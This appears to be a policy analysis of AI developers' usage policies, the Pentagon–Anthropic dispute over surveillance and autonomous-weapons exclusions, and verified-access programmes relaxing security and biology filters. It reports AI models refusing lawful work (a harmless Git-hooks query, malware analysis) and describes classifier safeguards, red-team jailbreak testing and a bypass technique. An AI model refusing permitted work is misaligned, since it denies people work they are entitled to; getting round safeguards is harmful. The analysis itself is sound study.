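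By contrast, Anthropic loosened its rules on politics. The June 2024 policy forbade promoting any "candidate, party, issue or position" and treated direct communication with officials as lobbying. Read literally, it stopped a parent from using Claude to write to a councillor in support of a new school crossing. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published a month before the presidential election, summarised the rule as a ban on political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the company had thought a broad ban appropriate while the risks were unknown, but users reported that it limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules focused on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. Rijo reports that in 2026 Anthropic also dropped the ban on "personalized vote or campaign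 targeting".

Usage data give some support for the narrower rules. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, while about 0.002% included requests that broke its election rules. A filter that blocked all election conversations would therefore have stopped roughly 250 permitted conversations for each forbidden one. The 0.002% figure is rough, since 0.002% of 250,000 is only five conversations. It is also a poor measure of organised campaigns, because one conversation with an agent can produce thousands of posts, and a propaganda office may not use the consumer app at all.

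Anthropic added the new section on deception because it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers both political and commercial deception. It also names newer methods, such as planting misleading web pages to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.

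The consolidation is incomplete, because the disinformation section still has its own item on fake personas. The new section can also cover harmless deception. An agent that pretends to be a confused pensioner to waste a telephone fraudster's time misleads somebody about whether they are dealing with a human, and no exception applies.

The additions and removals seem to have had different causes. In 2025 Anthropic added a section on computer intrusion, which it linked to risks, such as malware creation, that its investigators had described that March. It loosened the political rules after customers complained. The 2026 announcement lists the rules on physical actions separately from the changes Anthropic attributes to observed misuse, and those rules look more like preparation for what agents can now do. Relying on complaints and investigations is sensible, but it favours customers who speak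 up.

### The separate page for agents

In 2025 Anthropic put its examples for agents on a help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, instead of in the policy, and promised to add more as agents became more capable. A help page is easier to revise than contract terms. Some of the examples are usefully concrete, such as a ban on using agents to flood crisis helplines or to file abuse reports in bulk.

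The examples and the policy don't always match. Before the November 2026 revision, the page prohibited running commands that "attempt privilege escalation or system exploitation". Only the heading above that item, which referred to unauthorised access, suggested that a tester with the client's permission could do so. The page also prohibited compiling personal information to create profiles based on "personal circumstances", whatever the purpose. That would cover the reporter's file and probably a charity's notes on families that need help. Anthropic has said that the page does not replace the policy, which settles the legal question in the customer's favour, but a cautious customer who reads only the page will still drop work that the policy allows. The European Commission's guidelines have a similar status, but they explain the law's limits at length as well as giving examples of what it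 forbids.

### Other developers' lists in 2024

Anthropic's list was already unusually long in April 2024, two months before the first version in the table. Klyman counted 69 restrictions in it, compared with 46 each for OpenAI and Cohere. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published their restrictions as standalone policies, while other companies put theirs in a model's licence or in general terms of service.

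The counts measure how explicit a policy is, not how much it forbids. Klyman credited a policy with a restriction only if its language was nearly identical to the category's. A developer that simply banned all illegal use would score very low, although that ban would cover fraud, trafficking and most hacking. Even so, the comparison shows how little guidance many customers had. Surveillance and weapons each appeared explicitly in only seven policies, so a customer with the public records or the drone would usually have found no relevant entry. Nine policies mentioned political content.

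A developer with a short policy may also have a strict model. Klyman separates acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from rules about the model's own behaviour. Customers can read the policies but have to discover much of what the model will refuse by trial and error. Governments had done little to standardise the lists. Neither the EU's AI Act nor American companies' voluntary commitments to the White House required developers to restrict any particular use or to enforce their policies. Chinese guidance of February 2024, however, named 31 risks that developers had to address.

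### What the enforcement figures leave out

Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans. If each owner appealed only once, roughly 3.6% of the banned accounts had an appeal. About 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and the company reversed slightly more than one in a thousand of all bans.

Fewer than 99.9% of the bans may have been correct, because the company judged the appeals itself and some wrongly banned users may not have appealed. Someone who has lost a free account may find it easier to open another one or switch to a competitor than to appeal. People who create accounts in bulk for spam also have little reason to appeal, and they may account for many of the bans.

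The figures are even less useful for judging the wording of the policy. Anthropic doesn't separate bans for forbidden uses from bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bans the surveillance section led to. The figures also leave out tasks that a filter blocked without a ban, so they would not include the security firm whose phishing exercise failed.

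The company's single total for the six months also hides the effect of the 2025 revision, because the old wording applied for the first 76 days and the new wording for the remaining 108. Since November 2026 the policy has also let Anthropic act if it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version, as Rijo notes, required it to "learn" of one. The number of bans could therefore rise even if customers' behaviour and the list of forbidden uses stayed the same. Monthly counts of bans and successful appeals for each section would show which entries lead to mistaken bans and whether rewording them helps.

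## The Pentagon dispute: who decides what a forbidden category means

Most customers who disagree with Anthropic's reading of its usage policy can only appeal or use another model. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had more leverage. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic insisted on keeping its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the department declared the company a risk to national security.

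### Two exclusions and one demand

The department had its own version of the usage policy, since the public one bans operating weapons software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's version permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection by January 2026, but had always contained the two exclusions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without complaining about either exclusion, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

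That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court noted that the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a danger in the first threat and as essential to national security in the second.

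Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### Does analysing bought data count as surveillance?

American agencies can often buy phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst who studies those records may not be conducting "surveillance" if the word means collecting information about people, because someone else collected it. But if the word means finding out where people go and whom they meet, it doesn't matter who collected the records.

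Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in e-mails quoted by the California district court that AI makes new kinds of domestic surveillance possible and that current law does not deal with them. A group of agents could summarise the movements of a million people, which no team of analysts could read. On this view, even if the government can lawfully buy the data, whether it should be able to use agents to summarise it is a separate question.

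OpenAI tried twice to word the surveillance limit in its Pentagon contract. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the first version banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and orders it had just listed. The Intercept (2026) reported that the terms were widely criticized as vague. On 2 March OpenAI announced added language that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also agreed that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the use of commercially acquired personal data.

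The table applies each wording literally to three tasks that use bought phone records.

| Task | OpenAI's first wording | OpenAI's wording with the addition | Anthropic's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile the movements of a million Americans | Unclear, since bought data may not be "private" | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Follow one American | Allowed if the law allows it | Forbidden | Probably allowed, since one person is not "mass" |
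| Search for a foreign spy's contacts, some of them American | Allowed if the law allows it | Depends on whether the search deliberately tracks the Americans | Depends on how many people it covers |

OpenAI's addition explicitly addresses bought data and, unlike Anthropic's phrase, applies even when there is only one target. But it depends on intent. Anthropic had warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An agent that did this while looking for smugglers would not clearly break OpenAI's terms. The word "purposefully" causes a similar problem in the European ban on manipulation.

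The addition also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only surveillance that is already illegal. The reference to commercial data supports a broader reading, because it would add little if the ban did not cover lawful purchases. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. A limit on named users is much easier to check than a limit on purposes, but this one is not in the contract language that OpenAI published.

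### How much human involvement is enough?

The clearest case of a fully autonomous weapon is the one that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That system "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the strike. Cases are harder when a person does one of these jobs, or does it badly.

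Suppose software proposes 200 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one, which leaves 18 seconds per target. By the court's description, the weapon is not fully autonomous, because a person authorises every launch. But an officer who sees only a map reference and a confidence score can't contribute much judgement. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions, which would be true in this case too.

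The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. For example, a person who activates a ship's missile defences might exercise enough judgement without approving each shot.

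OpenAI's contract relies heavily on such policies. The Pentagon may not let the system direct autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. The clause does not apply where none of these requires human control. Anthropic's exclusion has no such condition, so it could rule out a weapon that the directive allows.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive, but in a sentence about testing and verification. The clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

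OpenAI puts more weight on technical limits. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own classifiers and involves security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only supply rules out use on a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a data centre. The classifiers would then have to recognise what the model was directing, and someone would first have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

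A more specific contract could state what the approving officer must see, how much time they must have, and whether they can reject a target without a superior's permission. A minimum of 30 seconds per target would be easy to check, although the military might then treat that as the normal time.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The California district court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond and misapplied the statute at issue in that case. It also rejected Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

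The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2-1 on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, so the company's free-speech claim failed. It also found that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed.

The two statutes define the risk differently, which matters to anyone drafting a list. The one in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The other covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product. If a court read "otherwise manipulate" as Parchomovsky and Stein read "dog, cat, or another pet", the phrase would cover only acts resembling sabotage. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the similar terms in the first statute "espionage verbs" for covert,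 hostile acts. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the majority's reading requires no "evidence of hostility or bad motive".

The courts also emphasised different facts. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that Anthropic trains into a model before delivery. These had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Both findings can be true, but the second would apply to almost any AI supplier. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems for the Pentagon and can update its classifiers, which gives it more influence after delivery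 than Anthropic had.

Anthropic cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas treated the same unpredictability as a reason for the Pentagon's concern about the supplier, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Neither ruling depended on the meaning of "mass surveillance"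 or "autonomous", so a win for Anthropic would not settle what those terms mean.

### Who should interpret the terms?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. Such knowledge is a strong reason to let Anthropic judge whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, but a much weaker reason to let it define surveillance. The objection to surveillance is mainly about citizens' rights, and Anthropic has no special authority over those.

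The Pentagon objected mainly that a supplier could interfere with operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. A commander with five suppliers might also have to work with five definitions of autonomy. Officials answer to Congress and the courts in a way that company executives do not.

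There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted an operational veto. A Pentagon official said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to an exclusion. The California district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would seldom have known there was anything to veto. But the Pentagon was reasonable to worry about having to call, because an officer can't wait for a company's lawyers during an attack, even if the call could only have made the rules looser.

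Letting the customer interpret the terms solves that problem, but the Pentagon would then be judging its own conduct, often in secret. People whose records are in a purchased database would rarely learn that anyone had searched it. A court could interpret the terms independently, but only after someone with enough information had sued. Judges may also hesitate to intervene. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited the risk of "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

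Congress is best placed to define mass surveillance, since its definition would bind every agency and apply no matter which supplier won the contract. The definition would also become part of what "any lawful use" means, which would leave the two sides less to dispute. But legislation is slow, and contracts need a rule in the meantime. One option is to let the customer act on its own written interpretation of the term during an operation, require it to keep a record, and have an arbitrator with a security clearance review disputes within a fixed time. The supplier could end the contract if it lost confidence, but it could not interrupt an operation.

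### Is "any lawful use" clearer?

The phrase has practical advantages. It is the same in every contract, and an officer in doubt can ask a military lawyer instead of a supplier. It also removes the risk that a company will later reinterpret its own terms.

But the phrase is only as clear as the law it refers to. Whether the government may analyse a million location records it has bought depends on constitutional doctrine, several statutes, executive orders and internal directives, some of which officials interpret in secret. In Diver's terms, the phrase is therefore less transparent than it looks. Its meaning also changes when the law does, even if nobody amends the contract. Anthropic's own ban on violating "any other applicable laws" has the same weakness.

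The Pentagon's best example of a confusing exclusion shows little confusion about wording. The D.C. Circuit referred to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to the California district court, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection. In a memorandum, the Pentagon called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. The Pentagon seems to have understood the exclusion well enough but doubted that Anthropic would keep interpreting it the same way.

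A named exclusion is clearer for the core cases. Nobody needs to research surveillance law to see that profiling a million Americans is a problem under a ban on mass surveillance. In borderline cases, "any lawful use" at least identifies a body of rules to consult, while "mass" doesn't specify a number. The drafters could have combined the two by permitting all lawful uses except those in a short list with definitions and examples. OpenAI's addition on commercial data moves in that direction.

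### Exemptions for governments

Anthropic's public usage policy allows the company to negotiate different terms with "certain governmental customers". Anthropic can tailor restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities if the restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment" to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. The customer's legal authority is therefore not sufficient on its own, and the Pentagon objected to the requirement that Anthropic also judge the restrictions and safeguards adequate.

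Export rules also treat official users differently. A standing American licence exception called GOV lets exporters send many listed items to US government agencies, and a narrower range to agencies of cooperating governments for official use. The exporter has to check the buyer, the item and the conditions, but doesn't have to decide whether the buyer's plans are harmful. Official status can make the rules stricter too, as it does for many foreign governments under the exception for hacking tools.

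The state writes the export exception and also benefits from it, so no supplier can hold the state to a narrower reading. Anthropic's clause lets the supplier define the exception instead, but it doesn't say which governments qualify, limit the concessions the company may make or require it to publish them. The clause could support a contract with a health ministry or a foreign secret police force, and Anthropic alone decides which to accept. Other customers could predict those decisions better if the policy listed the restrictions that no government contract can remove.

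## Verified access for cybersecurity and biology: when the same request is lawful for some users

Anthropic negotiates different terms with some governments, but a private security firm has to accept the public usage policy. The firm can sometimes get Anthropic to enforce that policy differently. Although the policy lets a firm attack a client's network with the client's permission, Anthropic's automatic filters block this work for most users because the filters can detect an attack but not the client's permission. Under verified access, an AI company checks a user's identity and purpose, then relaxes the blocking for that user without changing the list of forbidden uses.

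### From a written rule to a blocked request

Developers have to turn a rule such as "do not develop weapons" into examples before a classifier can apply it. Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a document that describes classes of allowed and disallowed content in ordinary language. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers for each class. Engineers train a classifier on these samples to score how likely new content is to be disallowed, and they choose the score above which the system blocks it.

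This process does not correct drafting mistakes. If the constitution copied the usage policy's item on adjusting a virus's virulence, the classifier would learn to block vaccine researchers too, and more training on the same samples would only make it block them more consistently.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company fixed one such filter, which blocked almost all biology questions when the Claude Fable 5 model was released in June 2026. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It still deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

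The blocking level determines how wide that margin is. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores 100,000 security requests, 200 of which come from attackers.

| Block requests that score above | Attackers' requests missed (of 200) | Lawful requests blocked (of 99,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 15,000 |

Lowering the level from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks about 32 more lawful requests for each additional attacker's request it stops. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks more than 800 lawful requests for each additional one. Stopping the last few attacks blocks so many lawful requests because those attacks look most like ordinary work.

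A company can reduce false blocks by raising the score at which its classifier blocks a request, but more misuse then gets through. It can also train a more accurate classifier, which reduces both false blocks and missed misuse. Or it can allow an activity it used to forbid, so that those requests no longer count as misuse. Customers see only fewer blocks in each case, so an announcement of a large reduction tells them little unless the company explains how it was achieved.

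### Low false-block rates on a narrow category

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), gave the first detailed figures. The researchers tested a Claude model with 10,000 machine-written attempts to extract forbidden weapons information, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. To measure over-blocking, they ran the system on 5,000 real conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

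The same researchers also recruited people to attack the system, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody found a single technique that got fully detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused too many harmless questions for ordinary use. The evidence that skilled people couldn't defeat the system therefore comes from a different version than the evidence that it rarely blocked lawful work.

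*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one-fortieth as much computing as the baseline, a classifier that judges every answer together with the conversation around it. Testers attacked the new design for more than 1,700 hours.

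These classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about weapons, which few customers ask. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it extended the blocking to most biology and chemistry and to offensive security work, and reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That limit is 100 times the 0.05% rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 5% includes correct blocks and a session can contain many requests. A false-block rate that is barely noticeable in a chat can regularly interrupt an agent, whose task may involve many requests. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of a false block, a task of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one.

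An average over all sessions also doesn't show who gets blocked. Most customers never mention a software exploit, so the blocks fall mainly on people whose jobs involve exploits. A customer who uses Fable to write marketing copy may never be blocked.

### One model with two names

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The company can therefore release a model widely without first deciding how far to trust each customer, and apply the strictest blocking only to people it has not checked.

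When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model usually answers instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocked security requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. This disrupts the user's work less than a refusal would, so Anthropic can set a lower threshold for blocking than it could if every block ended the work.

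Even with the substitute, an agent's task sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on one computer-use benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored zero on the tasks where the safeguards intervened. On a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of that five-point gap, even though the benchmark was meant to test programming.

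Anthropic has loosened Fable's filters several times since the launch.

| Change | Reported reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Biology update, August 2026 | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1 | Security interventions per coding session down about 60% | Fable 5's earlier safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Security blocks down about 60%, biology blocks down about 40% | Fable 5.1 |

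Combining the two sets of measurements gives a rough estimate that Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many security requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4) and about 9% as many biology requests (0.15 × 0.6). The estimate is rough because the tests covered different products. Anthropic also attributes part of the first 60% drop in blocked security requests to a decision to let Fable users search for software vulnerabilities. That part came from a change in the rule, so it isn't evidence that the classifier got better at applying it.

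The company has also described the biology figure in two ways. In August the 85% referred to all biology fallbacks, but in the Fable 5.1 announcement it referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right, most of the original blocks must have affected everyday questions, since the filter still stopped professional research after the update. None of these percentages gives the share of remaining blocks that affect lawful work. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, which would mean the reduction let through no more misuse.

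### What blocked users complained about

Security workers began to complain publicly in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic started blocking some requests to its Opus models. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for Git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The agent refused with a message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

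The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused a request to explain the code of a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which was attacking Claude Code users. In a forum thread called *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software wrote that most prompts to Opus 4.8 through the coding tool Cursor were blocked. Anthropic's application form sent the developer back to Cursor, whose staff replied that they were still working on access and would offer it to large customers first.

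These complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so they can't show how common false blocks are, but they do point to different faults. Helton's request looks harmless on any reading, which suggests that the classifier misapplied its rule. The request about the worm was for real malware analysis, and Anthropic had chosen to block much of that work for unverified users. In Diver's terms, that error was misspecification, and a more accurate classifier would also have blocked the request.

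Anthropic has since addressed some of these problems. Verified users can now apply through coding tools that support the programme, and those in the lowest tier can analyse malware. The current usage policy states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which corrects the accusation in the message Helton received. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models still have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work".

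### Who qualifies for relaxed security filters

Verified access began on a small scale. Before the current programmes existed, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that the organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and protected its information. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, it let a group of organisations that secure important software use an early Mythos model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic later added roughly 150 organisations in 15 countries.

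The Cyber Verification Program handles applications more systematically. Under its earlier rules, according to Anthropic, applicants could use a self-service form to unblock work with legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Work with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked whatever they wrote on the form. In October 2026 the company replaced this single level of relaxed access with the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

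| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
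| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can prove its standing with an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and show a recent contract, test report or client reference.

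Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a website with traffic) and any request with "stated malicious intent". The ban on denial-of-service attacks seems to conflict with the usage policy, whose exception for authorised testing appears to let a bank flood its own website to check whether it stays online. The programme also leaves the biology filters in place, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some legitimate requests blocked.

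An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but cannot appeal to a separate reviewer. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. By contrast, US officials normally tell an exporter why they intend to refuse a licence, and the exporter has 20 days to respond and can appeal a refusal. Reapplying to Anthropic is much faster, which matters more to most applicants, but a firm that Anthropic has misjudged may be refused every time.

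OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for a team. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted participants and trained it to refuse security work less often. Anthropic mostly varies the filters around one model, so it can change a customer's access without training another version.

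### Biologists waited longer

The filters for biology are harder to narrow because ordinary research closely resembles weapons work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also tested an early Mythos model on predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The model beat specialised software, even though the company had not explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

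After the August update, Fable could help a doctor interpret laboratory results but still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The American biology policy of July 2026 doesn't prohibit purely computational research, so Anthropic was blocking its best general model from doing work that a federal grant could lawfully pay for. The company had some reason to be stricter, because it was setting rules for anyone with an account, while a funding agency knows whom it is paying.

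Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with filters designed for research and development. Other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist can't use Mythos to write exploits. The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants when it released Fable 5.1. By November 2026, organisations doing biomedical research could apply.

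The written terms of OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* are narrower. The program is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. A retired virologist working alone cannot qualify, though a university laboratory may. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects.

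### How far verified access resembles an export licence

An individual export licence names the buyer, the item and the purpose, and a seller who ships something else breaks the law. Verified access specifies the same three things more loosely. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval e-mail to one firm, relaxed the blocking on listed accounts "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". The accounts correspond to the buyer, the relaxed blocking to the item, and the firm's own description to the purpose.

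The account is a weak substitute because a colleague may borrow it, or a thief may steal the key that lets a program connect to the model. Anthropic therefore requires stronger sign-in methods, and until 15 December 2026 Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days. In the higher tiers, an organisation must run background checks and keep the work on devices it controls. If it has more users in its Console account (the one for developers) than its tier allows, every workspace there loses the relaxed filters until the number comes down. These rules make sharing and theft harder, and an auditor could check most of them.

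Identity checks do much less to catch an approved user whose purpose changes. Suppose a tester with Red Team Access signs in from a company laptop and asks for an exploit that works on a former employer's server. The tester passes every check because this is the person Anthropic approved. In-house teams must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't receive the approval letter for each test. It relies on records of what approved users do, including automatic flags that staff can review, and on monitoring that may have to connect many separate steps.

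Most verified access is closer to the American licence exception for cybersecurity exports than to an individual licence, because nobody approves each request in advance. Work for clients is more tightly controlled. The security firm from the earlier example, which a retail chain had allowed to test its network, would need Red Team Access and then a separate approval for its testing service. At the target processing times, this would take about three weeks. The firm's own staff would have to operate the model and review the results before the chain received a report, much as an export licence may forbid a buyer to pass the goods on.

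Providers such as Anthropic can cut off an account during a task, whereas a government can't recall a pump that has reached a weapons plant. But cutting off the account doesn't take back an exploit that the agent has already written.

Real export controls can also override a company's own system. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government imposed controls in response to a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The suspension affected customers who had done nothing wrong, whereas withdrawing a verified account affects only one customer.

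### Independent and foreign researchers

Defense Access covers much of what a freelance bug hunter does, including confirming that a flaw is real. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. This restriction is reasonable on security grounds, because a lone applicant has no employer to run background checks or manage devices, and an attacker can pose as a freelancer more easily than as an accredited firm. American officials gave much the same reason in 2022 for requiring exporters to check foreign bug hunters.

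Eligibility for verified access depends more on the applicant's legal form than on the risk. A testing firm can prove its standing with one recent CVE credit, which is public recognition for reporting a software vulnerability, while an individual with 20 of them can't apply. Anthropic could accept a long public record of responsible reports in place of a company registration, limit individuals approved this way to a single managed device, and review their work more often. It would have to pay for the extra reviews, and a few dishonest people with good records would gain access.

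Nationality raises a harder problem. Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add partners at home and abroad. An earlier version of the programme's rules, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the chance that somebody could divert the capabilities or that a government could compel access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

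A foreign government might force a local firm to hand over its account, even if the firm is honest. But a hospital in that country needs to find the security holes in its network just as much as one in Ohio does. How much a refusal harms the hospital depends on what else it can use. When commercial filters stopped an investigation by Hugging Face's team, the team turned to a downloadable model, which attackers can also download. Blocking access improves security most when the restricted model is far better than the free alternatives, but that is also when defenders lose the most by being shut out.

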